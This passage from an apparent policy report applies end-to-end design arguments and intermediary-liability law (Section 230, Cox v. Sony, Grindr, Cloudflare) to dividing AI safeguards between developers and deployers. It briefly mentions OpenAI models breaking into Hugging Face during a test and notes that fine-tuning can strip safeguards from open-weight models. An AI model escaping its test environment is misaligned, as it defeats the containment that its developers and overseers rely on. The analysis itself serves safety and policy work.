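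Blumenthal and Clark accept that end-to-end arguments offer users no protection from their own mistakes, and that unconstrained users create a need for accountability in case they cause harm. They also write that believing in user empowerment does not validate these arguments, and that an end-to-end argument was never appropriate for a requirement that can be met only inside the network.

In their example of spam, a mail provider can delete a message before delivery or the recipient can delete it afterwards. Either way the message is gone, but the two options use up different people's time and network capacity. If a million people each spend ten seconds a day deleting spam, together they lose almost 2,800 hours a day. A filter at the mail provider might save most of that time, at the provider's expense. The choice between the two is therefore partly a choice about who should bear the burden.

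Later political disputes blurred this distinction. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) notes that people had invoked the argument in debates about "freedom" and "neutrality". Some net neutrality campaigners took it to forbid operators from actively managing traffic, even to improve their customers' experience. The report *Designed for Change* (2009) disputes that reading. So even for networks, the argument did not settle what an operator may do, let alone what it owes to people its customers harm.

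### When nobody can rely on the ends

Blumenthal and Clark point out that in the original examples, both ends want the transfer to succeed. By 2001 many people on the internet were sending spam, breaking into computers or flooding websites with traffic. A safeguard that depends on the sender's cooperation does not work against them. Blumenthal and Clark observe, for instance, that no government could compel terrorists to use only software that complies with the law.

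Many honest users had also become less reliable, because most were no longer technologists. Blumenthal and Clark ask how likely a consumer is to make at least one mistake when setting up every device separately. If the chance of a mistake is five percent per device, someone with ten devices has a 40 percent chance of making at least one. Moving the settings to a common control point would reduce that risk, but it would also give attackers a single target.

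The 1984 paper already contained an exception of this kind. An application can encrypt its own messages better than the network can, because it can manage its own keys and keep the data hidden until it reaches the receiving application. But a misbehaving program can't be relied on to stop itself from sending secrets out in readable form, so it makes sense for the network to encrypt data automatically as an extra barrier.

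In 2002, Moors's *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”* turned such exceptions into a general test. Before placing a function, a designer should ask who is responsible for it and how far that party can trust others to perform it. Moors notes that most applications skip the careful file check and rely on TCP, the communication software that resends lost packets, even though TCP can't detect an error that occurs while the computer writes the file to disk. Application programmers accept this because they trust the local computer and because reliable transfer software is hard to write. Moors suggests giving them such functions in ready-made libraries.

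A small AI deployer is in much the same position as these programmers. It relies on a model's developer because testing a model is difficult and costly, and because it assumes the developer has done the testing properly. This reliance does not by itself create a legal duty, but it makes it foreseeable that some deployers will skip checks they wrongly believe somebody else has done.

Moors's main counterexample to end-to-end design is congestion control. When a network is overloaded, somebody has to reduce the traffic. TCP leaves this largely to the sending computers, which slow down when packets go missing. Moors objects that congestion is easier to locate from inside the network, and that a commercial network operator has no reason to trust senders to slow down for everyone else's benefit. The arrangement has still worked better than this objection would suggest. Most people never decide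 whether to slow down, because a relatively small number of software makers made it the default in their operating systems and millions of users kept that default.

Defaults of this kind are one reason *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) rejects the idea that network design can be neutral. "There is no such thing as value-neutral design," Clark and colleagues write, because designers' choices about interfaces and protocols influence what everybody else can do. They give the example of internet providers that charge customers more for running a server at home. Designing a tunnel that disguises the type of traffic would shift power from the providers to the customers, while deciding against one would leave it with the providers.

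David Clark, who co-wrote the original argument, also co-wrote this paper and the 2001 one with Blumenthal, and he does not abandon the argument in either. Clark and his colleagues still think keeping the network open to new applications matters most, because nobody can know in advance which ones will succeed. They also defend the old advice to build a general mechanism and let users set the policy, as long as designers remember that the mechanism limits which policies are available. But they acknowledge that for inexperienced users "choice may be a burden, not a blessing", and they expect other companies to sell those users software with the choices already made. In their 2011 paper, Clark and Blumenthal apply the question of trust to the design of applications as well as networks.

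For AI, these revisions weaken the claim that upstream developers should do as little as possible. A general-purpose model can still allow unforeseen uses while having considerate defaults. But the revisions don't support moving every safeguard upstream, because a party in the middle may also be untrustworthy. Blumenthal and Clark worried that internet providers would use their position to restrict what customers could do, and AI developers could do the same in the name of safety.

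### Forged addresses

Apart from issues of trust, a function may not be performed because the party best placed to do it gains very little from doing so.

Every internet packet carries its sender's address, but the sending computer writes that address and can falsify it. An attacker can put a victim's address on small requests and send them to thousands of public servers. The servers then send larger replies to the victim and overwhelm its connection. Better software on the victim's computer can't solve the problem, because the replies fill the connection before the software can reject them.

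The operator of the network where the forged packets start is in a much better position, because it knows which addresses its customers use and can discard packets with any other source address without reading their contents. This is called source-address filtering, and internet engineers have recommended it since 2000. It needs some care, because a customer connected to two providers may have a good reason to send packets through one with an address from the other.

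But filtering mostly protects other people. Suppose it costs a network $20,000 a year and prevents $500,000 of damage, of which only $5,000 would have fallen on the network itself. Society gains $480,000 overall, but the network loses $15,000. The network's protection from attacks that start elsewhere depends on whether other networks filter. A manager who looks only at the network's own budget won't filter, and attackers only have to find networks that don't.

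Clark and colleagues describe a similar case, a failed plan to offer better service to traffic that needed it, such as internet telephone calls. Providers would have had to pay for new equipment with no assurance of extra revenue, and customers had no effective way to favour the providers that took part. Clark and colleagues conclude that engineers should design the payment and competition along with the technology.

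AI developers and deployers can both end up paying for safeguards that mainly benefit others. A developer that spends months testing a model for dangerous abilities mainly protects bystanders, and a small firm that adds an approval step mainly protects its customers' patients. The party best able to provide a safeguard therefore may not provide it, and moving the task upstream can simply give it to another party with too little reason to do it.

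### Infected computers at 200 internet providers

Evidence on how much intermediaries can do comes from research on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The computers' owners often don't know about the infection. An infected machine may still work well enough for its owner while it sends spam to strangers, so the owner has limited reason to pay for better protection.

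van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, wanted to know whether the companies that connect people to the internet could make a difference. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used for real mail. Between 2005 and 2008 it received 63 billion spam messages and connections from about 138 million internet addresses. Since infected machines sent an estimated 80 to 90 percent of all spam, an address that contacted the trap probably belonged to one. The researchers then matched the addresses to 200 internet providers that held most of the market in 40 countries.

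Spam was concentrated among a few internet providers. The world had between 4,000 and 100,000 providers, depending on the definition, but ten of them accounted for about 30 percent of the addresses that sent spam, and 50 accounted for more than half. Adding the other 150 providers in the study raised the share by only eight percentage points. Most of the important providers were well-known companies that a government could easily contact.

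Some providers also had about a hundred times as many infected addresses as others of similar size. Even within a single country, the difference was often more than tenfold. These differences persisted, with 34 providers among the 50 with the most infected addresses in all four years. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines on the Internet* (2010) summarised the findings by noting that providers' performance stayed quite stable even though attacks changed rapidly.

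van Eeten and colleagues infer that providers have considerable freedom to decide how much they do about infections. This seems likely, since national law and general economic conditions can't explain differences between companies in the same country. But the study measured infections, not what each provider did about them, and some providers may simply have had more careful customers. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 36 percent of the variation in infected addresses per customer.

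Counting addresses is also an imperfect way to count machines, because several computers can share one address and one computer can use several over time. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with daily averages and with the volume of spam, and generally found the same patterns. Some providers stop customers' computers from sending email directly, which hides infected machines from the trap. In various cases, though, the infected machines switched to the provider's own mail servers, and the volume of spam recovered within about a month. The data are from 2005 to 2008, so they are useful as evidence about intermediaries but not as a picture of cybercrime today.

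Per customer, large providers did slightly better than small ones, although many security specialists had believed that large providers performed worst because they were too big for other networks to block. Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that their size may have forced them to automate the work. Revenue per customer made no difference. If something similar holds for AI, a large company may be a better place for a safeguard because it can build the safeguard once and run it automatically, whatever it earns from each user.

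Providers did not necessarily do all they could to help. In earlier research, van Eeten and Bauer had found a provider with more than four million customers that contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections. At the five percent infection rate researchers typically estimated, about 200,000 of its customers' machines would have been infected. Even at one percent, the total would have been 40,000.

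van Eeten and colleagues do not conclude that providers should have paid for all this work. The providers had not infected anyone's computer, and helping a customer to clean one is expensive. (Whether the law should hold intermediaries liable for what others do is a separate matter.) Germany found a way to share the burden by setting up a government-funded call centre to which providers could send customers with infected machines. The providers knew which customers needed help, the customers had the machines, and taxpayers covered the cost of the advice.

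Like an internet provider, a company that hosts an AI model has a continuing connection to its customers and can warn or disconnect them. A developer that has published a model's weights has no such connection.

### Which AI safeguards belong where

"Safety" covers many functions, so whether it belongs at the endpoints has to be decided for each safeguard. The answer depends on who has the information and access needed to complete the safeguard, whether that party is able and willing to do so, and whether help from someone else would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. The table applies the first of these questions to some common safeguards.

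| Safeguard | Who is needed to complete it | What others can add |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a summary with the patient's allergy list | Deployer | The developer can report how often the model omits allergies |
| Deciding which records an agent may reach | Deployer | The framework's maintainers can supply permission controls with cautious defaults |
| Disclosing what is in the training data | Upstream developer | Deployers can say what they need to know |
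| Testing a model for dangerous abilities before anyone else has it | Upstream developer | Outside testers can help if the developer gives them access |
| Containing a model during the developer's own tests | Upstream developer | Outside experts can inspect the test environment |
| Making a model obey a product's standing instructions | Both | Outside testers can measure how often it disobeys |
| Detecting misuse of a hosted model | Both | Victims and security researchers can report attacks |
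| Repairing a fault in a model that is already in use | Both | Users can report the fault |

Safeguards need a deployer when they depend on facts about a particular setting. A model's developer can't see a patient's allergy list or the fraudulent page behind a link in a phishing email. It also can't know whether a doctor's practice would want an agent to change a prescription without approval. Supporters of safety at the point of use are right about these safeguards, and better behaviour from the developer would not remove the need for a deployer.

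They are wrong about safeguards that have to work before a model is deployed. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, no deployer could have contained them. Deployers also can't decide how thoroughly a developer tests a model before release. They can run their own tests afterwards, but if the weights are public by then, anyone who wants to use the model for harm can test it too.

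Safeguards that need both parties are the easiest to neglect, since each may assume that the other has done its part. The four-person firm's standing instructions, for example, work only as well as the developer has trained the model to follow them. If the firm notices that the model keeps leaving out a particular drug, the developer may have to fix the fault, and the firm must then install the new version. A host may notice that an account is sending suspicious requests, while the deployer knows whether the customer behind them is a security company. Agent protocols divide duties similarly and can have the same gaps.

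AI also differs from the careful file transfer in that checks on a model's output are much less reliable than a checksum, which strengthens the case for help from upstream. A checksum catches nearly every error, so a more reliable network saves time but hardly affects how many damaged files get through. Suppose, by contrast, that a model omits the allergy from 1 percent of the summaries that should contain one, and the firm's own check catches 90 percent of these omissions. Out of 10,000 such summaries, 100 omit the allergy and ten of those get past the check. If the developer reduces the omission rate to 0.2 percent, only two get past. To achieve the same result alone, the firm would need a check that caught 98 percent of omissions.

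This calculation assumes that the check works equally well in both cases, but a doctor who rarely finds a mistake may read the summaries less carefully. If the firm uses the same model to write and check the summaries, the model may also miss an allergy twice for the same reason. The benefit of a better model could therefore be smaller than calculated, but it would rarely disappear.

Deployers who mean harm will not add an approval step or monitor themselves, so a safeguard against them has to be somewhere they can't remove it. A host can keep one on its own computers. With open weights, a safeguard inside the model offers weaker protection because a little fine-tuning can remove it. The remaining defences are the developer's decisions before release and barriers that other people control, such as an email scanner or a bank's fraud checks.

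Lampson's compromise does not work well against such people either. Closed models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, which suggests that an honest security researcher may need to switch off a safeguard. A host can check who is asking and make an exception for the researcher, but a developer that publishes weights has to give everyone the same model, so a criminal can switch off any safeguard that the researcher can.

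## What happened when the law shielded intermediaries

The botnet study suggests that many internet providers could have done more about their customers' infected machines, but the law seldom penalized them for doing less. Judges and legislators have long protected companies that carry or host other people's messages. The conditions they attached to that protection varied widely, and largely determined whether the company, its customers or their victims had to deal with the harm.

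### Carriers that had to serve everyone

The oldest protection, given to common carriers, came with heavy duties. Under English common law, which American courts adopted, a ferryman or haulier who offered to carry goods for the public was a common carrier and had to serve anyone willing to pay a reasonable price. Common carriers also had to pay for goods they lost or damaged, even if they had been careful, except in a few cases such as natural disasters.

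When telegraph and telephone companies became common carriers, courts held them less responsible for the content of messages, because a company that isn't allowed to choose its customers can hardly be held responsible for what they say. In 1974, for example, New York's highest court rejected a bishop's claim against a telephone company. A customer had rented equipment that played defamatory recordings about the bishop to anyone who called, and the company had left the service running after the bishop complained.

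AI developers don't accept this bargain. They choose their customers and train their models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic turned down certain military uses. American internet providers also have no general federal duty to serve everyone on equal terms, because a federal appeals court struck down the latest rules treating them as common carriers in January 2025. The protections that internet companies rely on come from other laws.

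### Section 230 and the T-shirt seller who wasn't

In the early 1990s, American online services took on legal risk by moderating their forums, so the safest course was not to review posts at all. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, which did not review what people posted, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. The judge compared the company to a bookshop, which can't be expected to read every book. In 1995 a New York judge treated CompuServe's competitor Prodigy as a publisher, responsible for an anonymous attack on a brokerage firm, because Prodigy had content rules and people to enforce them.

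Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which gives online services two protections. The first bars anyone from treating a service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The second protects services that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. Neither protection applies to federal criminal law or to intellectual property law, such as copyright.

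Congress wanted companies to moderate content. Section 230 protects them whether they do so strictly, lightly or not at all, so it does not reward neutrality.

The first major appeal showed how much this could harm a victim. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats and, at the worst point, a call about every two minutes. He could not easily change the number because he ran his business from it. He told AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but others followed.

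Zeran, who never learned who had posted the advertisements, argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher. A bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning it is defamatory can become liable, and he thought the same should apply to AOL once he had complained. The appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online* disagreed in 1997. It reasoned that if complaints could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly, and the easiest response would be to remove whatever anyone complained about. Other courts followed this decision for years, so a service could usually ignore a complaint without becoming liable.

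### Protection with conditions

Copyright owners got more protection, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields online services from liability for their users' infringements only if the services meet certain conditions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, a service must have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. If it stores users' material, it must also remove items that a copyright owner reports, a system known as notice and takedown. The user can object, and the service may then put the material back unless the owner sues.

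The European Union applies a similar condition to illegal content of every kind. Under rules from 2000, now in the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable for it as long as it doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it does. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and must tell users why they restricted their material. All but small online platforms must also handle appeals, and the largest must assess the risks their design creates. Fines can reach six percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

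Under European law, a host must be neutral to keep its exemption from liability. It loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In a 2011 case about counterfeit cosmetics, the EU's top court held that eBay could not claim to be neutral about offers it had helped sellers to present or promote. This is close to the view that responsibility follows control, since the court looked at what eBay did rather than what it called itself.

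The differences matter most after a victim has complained and the company has done nothing:

| Company | Legal position after it ignores a justified complaint |
|---|---|
| Telephone company | Usually not liable, and generally has to keep serving the customer |
| American website, under Section 230 | Usually not liable, and free to remove the material or leave it |
| American website, for copyright | Loses its special protection, though the owner must still prove that it is liable |
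| European host | Loses its exemption, and national law determines whether it must pay |

Such conditions still leave most of the searching to victims. A copyright owner has to find and report each copy, and so does a person whose intimate pictures are spreading, often without a company's money or software.

### Suppliers who know about misuse

Section 230 doesn't apply to copyright. The Supreme Court has decided when a supplier is liable for helping customers infringe in a separate line of cases, starting with Sony v. Universal (1984), which was about home video recorders.

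Film studios sued Sony because some owners of its Betamax video recorder used it to copy films and programmes illegally. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable, since the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In 2005 the Court ruled against Grokster, whose software let people exchange files directly with one another. It held that a supplier could be liable for encouraging piracy even if its technology also had lawful uses. Grokster had encouraged piracy by, for example, marketing to former users of the file-sharing service Napster.

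*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied similar reasoning to terrorism. Relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding the Islamic State group, because its supporters used their platforms and the companies' algorithms recommended its content. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the families had not shown that the companies knowingly gave substantial help to the attack. The companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users, and their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what the content was.

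In March 2026 the Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies pay specialist firms to detect illegal downloads and report the internet addresses involved. Over two years, Cox, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, received at least 163,148 of these notices but cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Many of the notices may have concerned the same accounts, and Cox also sent warnings and suspended some customers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

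An appeals court had already ordered a new trial on damages, law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Cox had said that it might then have to pay as much as $1.5 billion (Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026)). The Supreme Court ended the case, holding that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. Knowing that customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. To prove intent, a copyright owner must show either that the provider actively encouraged infringement, for example by advertising a fast connection for pirated films, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

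All nine justices agreed that Cox should win. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected to limiting liability to these two routes. According to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, she relied on the general law of aiding and abetting, which the Court had discussed in *Taamneh*. Under her approach, a provider could still be liable if it meant to help a particular infringer. She also warned that providers now had little reason to meet the conditions of the 1998 law, because they no longer needed its protection. The majority replied that the 1998 law created defences, not liability.

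Her warning seems right about incentives, at least for internet providers, because conditions on a liability shield influence only companies that would be liable without it. The decision has already helped others. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* reports that in April the Court set aside a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas provider and told a lower court to reconsider the case.

Cox's side also has a good argument, which is that an internet address often serves a whole household or business, so cutting it off punishes people who did nothing wrong. After the ruling, Cox said that internet providers "are not copyright police" (PBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Cox in copyright battle with record labels*). Record companies can still sue the people who download music, but this shifts losses onto individuals. When they did so in the 2000s, one Minnesota woman ended up owing $222,000 for sharing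 24 songs.

### A victim with nobody useful to sue

Unlike record companies, Matthew Herrick, a New York actor, had no lawyers or detection software when a former boyfriend began impersonating him on the dating app Grindr in 2016. The fake profiles invited strangers to visit Herrick at home and at work for sex, and warned them that he might pretend to resist. More than a thousand men came over several months. Herrick and people close to him complained to Grindr about a hundred times. According to his lawsuit, Scruff, a smaller competitor, had removed a fake profile and blocked the former boyfriend's devices within a day of Herrick's complaint.

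Herrick sued Grindr for selling a defective product. He argued that his claim concerned the app's design, not what anyone had written, because the app lacked ordinary safeguards against abusive users. The courts held in 2018 and 2019 that his claims still depended on the former boyfriend's messages, and that Section 230 therefore barred them. Herrick could still sue the former boyfriend, whom police had arrested, but Grindr was not liable, even though it was the only company able to keep the profiles off its app.

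A European court might have treated Herrick differently. In December 2025, the EU's top court considered a false advertisement on a Romanian website that used a woman's photographs and telephone number to present her as offering sexual services. The website removed it within an hour, but copies had already spread. The court ruled that the exemption for hosts did not protect the website from its duties under data protection law. Before publishing an advertisement containing such sensitive information, the website had to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. This protects bystanders much better than a duty to respond to complaints, but it makes anonymous posting harder and small websites more expensive to run.

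The case for American immunity is strongest when a company can't tell whether a complaint is true. A restaurant may complain about an honest review, or a politician about an accurate accusation. Herrick's complaints were easier to judge because Grindr could have asked him to prove his identity. The courts did not have to consider this difference, since Section 230 protected Grindr either way.

### Suits over product design

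Lawyers have since had more success with the argument that failed for Herrick. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash to sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed. The parents claimed that the feature encouraged reckless driving. Snap had designed the feature, so the claim did not depend on what any user had posted.

Thousands of families, school districts and states have used similar reasoning against social media companies, accusing them of designing endless feeds, notifications and other features that addict children. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman and awarded her $6 million. Meta argued that she had been addicted to other people's content, not to its platforms (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*), but in June a judge refused to overturn the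 verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed.

Ortutay and Huamani (2026) report in *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies* that New Mexico won $375 million from Meta in the same month, and that a judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million in August. The judge also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and restricted AI chatbots. He found that Section 230 did not protect Meta's product design, algorithms or features meant to keep users engaged. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts had also interpreted the law narrowly. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) suggests that ruling may have eliminated the law's protection in the state.

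Then, on 26 August, during a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to settle with dozens of states for $17 billion (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). Ortutay and Huamani later put the total at up to $18 billion. That is about a month of the company's 2025 revenue. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Meta also promised daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours and better checks on users' ages. Some of these changes are secure defaults, which Meta could add once for millions of families.

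The most recent cases have also ended in settlements. Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test trial on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). On 2 November Snap settled with two teenagers who blamed its app for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements can compensate victims and change products, but they don't establish whether the companies broke the law.

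The higher federal courts haven't settled how Section 230 applies either. On 10 August, an appeals court let about 2,400 lawsuits continue without deciding that question (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). It held only that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's decision to deny it Section 230 immunity.

The companies have also described their feeds in ways that are hard to reconcile with neutrality. While Meta was blaming other people's content in Los Angeles, it joined TikTok and Google in challenging a California law that restricts addictive feeds for children. The companies argued that choosing what to show was their own constitutionally protected speech. The judge disagreed and likened the feeds to a mirror of users' interests (Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026)). That ruling is on appeal too.

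The two arguments can be legally consistent. A newspaper expresses an opinion when it chooses which readers' letters to print, even though it didn't write them, and Section 230 protects many such choices online. But a company that uses its own judgment to choose what a child sees can't also call itself a neutral carrier.

### Cloudflare and the power to disconnect

Cloudflare has argued for neutrality more thoughtfully than most companies, and has found it harder to maintain. It protects websites from attackers who try to knock them offline by flooding them with traffic. A controversial site may not survive long without this protection, so withdrawing it can force the site offline even if no court has found anything illegal there.

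In August 2017 Cloudflare stopped serving the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website that had mocked a woman killed at a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The site had also claimed that Cloudflare's managers secretly agreed with it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told employees that he did it because he woke up in a bad mood, and said publicly that nobody should have that power. Two years later he dropped the forum 8chan, where a gunman who killed more than 20 people in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a manifesto.

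On 31 August 2022 Prince and a colleague defended a stricter policy of neutrality. They compared Cloudflare's security services to a telephone company, which doesn't disconnect people for saying awful things. After the first two withdrawals, they wrote, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights organisations. The best argument for neutrality in infrastructure is that a company that has disconnected one customer finds it harder to tell a government that it can't disconnect another.

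Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users had organised harassment campaigns against a transgender streamer, Clara Sorrenti, and many other people. Prince said that threats on the site had escalated within 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life, and that the police could not act quickly enough. Cloudflare described the decision as an exceptional response to an emergency, but it departed from the position the company had taken when it compared itself to a telephone company.

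Section 230 would probably have protected Cloudflare whether it kept these customers or dropped them. Cloudflare had the legal protection of a telephone company but no duty to serve, so its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had to decide, without a hearing for the websites or a procedure for their victims. He wanted governments to provide more legitimate rules.

Cutting sites off also achieved less than either side might have expected. The Daily Stormer found another supplier, and 8chan returned under a new name. In *No Easy Way Out*, Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson studied the campaign against Kiwi Farms, in which several technology companies took part. The forum had outages for some weeks, and some of its users moved to Telegram, but most activity later returned to the original site. One intermediary's refusal can protect people in an emergency, but the protection may not last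 if competitors will take the customer.

### What the protections were worth, and to whom

Supporters credit legal protection with the growth of the American internet. The legal scholar Anupam Chander has argued that this protection helps explain why so many large internet companies started in the United States rather than in Europe or Asia. The timing fits, but the United States also had more venture capital, a larger single market and better-connected universities.

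The economist Josh Lerner (2011) came closer to isolating the effect of the law. In 2008 an American appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision did not itself make the copies when customers recorded programmes on its computers, which lowered the legal risk for companies planning to store customers' files. Lerner compared how investment in cloud computing changed after the decision in America and in Europe, where it did not apply. He estimated that the decision brought American companies between $728 million and $1.3 billion in additional venture capital over two and a half years. The comparison is sensible, but the financial crisis hit both regions in the same period and may not have affected them equally. The ruling also clarified only who makes a copy, which is narrower than immunity for everything a user does.

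There is stronger evidence that making companies liable on notice suppresses lawful speech. In 2004 the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom put a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, on websites hosted by ten providers, then complained to each provider in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven removed the text. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, a much larger American study by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016), sampled automated copyright notices from a set of about 108 million requests. About 4 percent concerned material that clearly wasn't the work in question, which implies about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. More than a quarter were questionable for other reasons. The *Zeran* court was therefore realistic to fear that companies would simply remove whatever people complained about.

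Section 230 also saves companies the cost of defending themselves. David Ardia (2010) found in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels* that more than a third of claims in the early decisions survived a Section 230 defence. Even when companies won, courts took almost a year on average to decide. In Techdirt, Mike Masnick argues that the law's main benefit is early dismissal of weak lawsuits, so he objects to the August ruling on appeals. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that Meta can afford a long case, while smaller services may remove users' posts to avoid one.

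Suppose a small forum faces three weak lawsuits a year. If immunity lets it end each one early for $40,000, it spends $120,000. If each instead continues until both sides have exchanged evidence, at $300,000, it spends $900,000 and probably closes. Meta could easily afford either sum. Immunity can therefore protect small intermediaries, and removing it can strengthen the largest ones.

The harm to victims is harder to measure, because people who have no claim rarely appear in court statistics. Nobody knows how many people in Herrick's position never found a lawyer. Zeran and Herrick had to watch for new posts, report them and deal with the strangers who responded, while the companies decided how much to spend on helping. Large platforms did spend heavily on moderation despite their immunity, often to keep advertisers and users. But advertisers' concerns gave Grindr little reason to help one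 man who had already stopped using the app.

Removing a protection doesn't necessarily help victims either. In 2018 Congress made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days. By 2021, the US Government Accountability Office had found only one prosecution under the law's new criminal offence. It also reported that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence because the market had moved to websites abroad. This is a reason to ask companies to take specific precautions, such as acting on a proven case of impersonation, instead of making them liable so broadly that they abandon a whole service.

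### When an AI model writes the words

Section 230 protects a company only from claims about information that "another" party provided. The law treats anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. A chatbot that invents a libel has generated words that no user supplied, unlike a website that displays a libel someone else wrote.

Courts have already drawn this line for ordinary websites, using two related tests that Cistulli (2026) calls the material contribution test and the neutral tools test. The best-known example is a 2008 decision about Roommates.com, which required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The appeals court denied the company immunity for those questions because the company had helped create the allegedly discriminatory content. But it granted immunity for an open comment box,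 a neutral tool in which people could write whatever they liked. Losing immunity meant the company had to defend its questions in court, and it won in 2012 because the court decided that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

A federal judge in California applied this reasoning to AI in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a scam involving a Chinese penny stock said that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them in (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). They alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated images and text for the scammers. The judge held that, if true, this degree of participation was "not protected by section 230" (Tushnet, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, 2026).

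The law firm Finnegan notes that on the same day, the judge reached a different conclusion about Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, another case about allegedly fraudulent advertisements. He dismissed that complaint, and the financial advisers who brought it later dropped their claims about the advertisements themselves (The Next Web (2026)). *Bouck* is only an early ruling on the victims' allegations, and "the plaintiffs lose anyway", according to the title of an account by the law professor Eric Goldman (2026).

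Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers remains unsettled. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, told Reason that it does not. Character.AI had not invoked it in the *Garcia* case when Fortune (2025) asked about it. Some scholars think a user's prompt may make the user partly an author, which could matter when someone asks a chatbot to repeat a rumour. But using AI doesn't automatically remove the protection. According to Crowell & Moring, a court held in 2024 that X was still protected when it used AI to moderate users' posts.

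In 2026 a German court issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI summaries of search results had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. Techdirt reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. An ordinary list of search results would have pointed to what other people had written.

The history of intermediary liability therefore fits some parts of the AI supply chain better than others. A host such as Hugging Face stores files that other people made, much as a website stores posts. An agent protocol carries messages between programs, although its designers decide what permissions those messages need. A developer that runs its own model for customers is unlike a telephone company, because it produces the output and can watch how people use it. The component-parts rule fits a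 developer that publishes open weights better than Section 230 does, because that developer neither carries the output nor produces it on its own computers. The White House's proposal to protect developers from liability for other people's unlawful conduct would give both kinds of developer something closer to the immunity that websites have.

*Cox* may already help AI developers in copyright cases. If a user gets a model to reproduce a copyrighted picture, the developer can argue that it neither encouraged the copying nor built a tool useful only for copying. Jones Day expects copyright owners to answer that an internet provider only supplies a connection, while an AI developer trained its model on their works and made deliberate choices that affect what the model produces. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

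The difference between carrying and generating is fairly clear in the case of the patient whose penicillin allergy disappeared from her record. The doctor's notes included the allergy. If the four-person firm's tool had stored those notes and displayed them unchanged, the firm could have said that it only carried the doctor's words. But the tool wrote its own summary and left out the allergy.

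## Who should secure an agent protocol

An agent protocol mostly carries messages between programs, as a telephone company carries calls, but its designers often also publish code that other developers build on. In 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the subject of a public dispute over who should make its published code safe to use.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Before MCP, a developer who wanted an AI application to use a database or a calendar often had to write a connector for each one. MCP gives applications, databases and other tools a standard way to communicate. The host is the AI application, a server is a program that offers data or tools, and a client is the part of the host that connects to a server.

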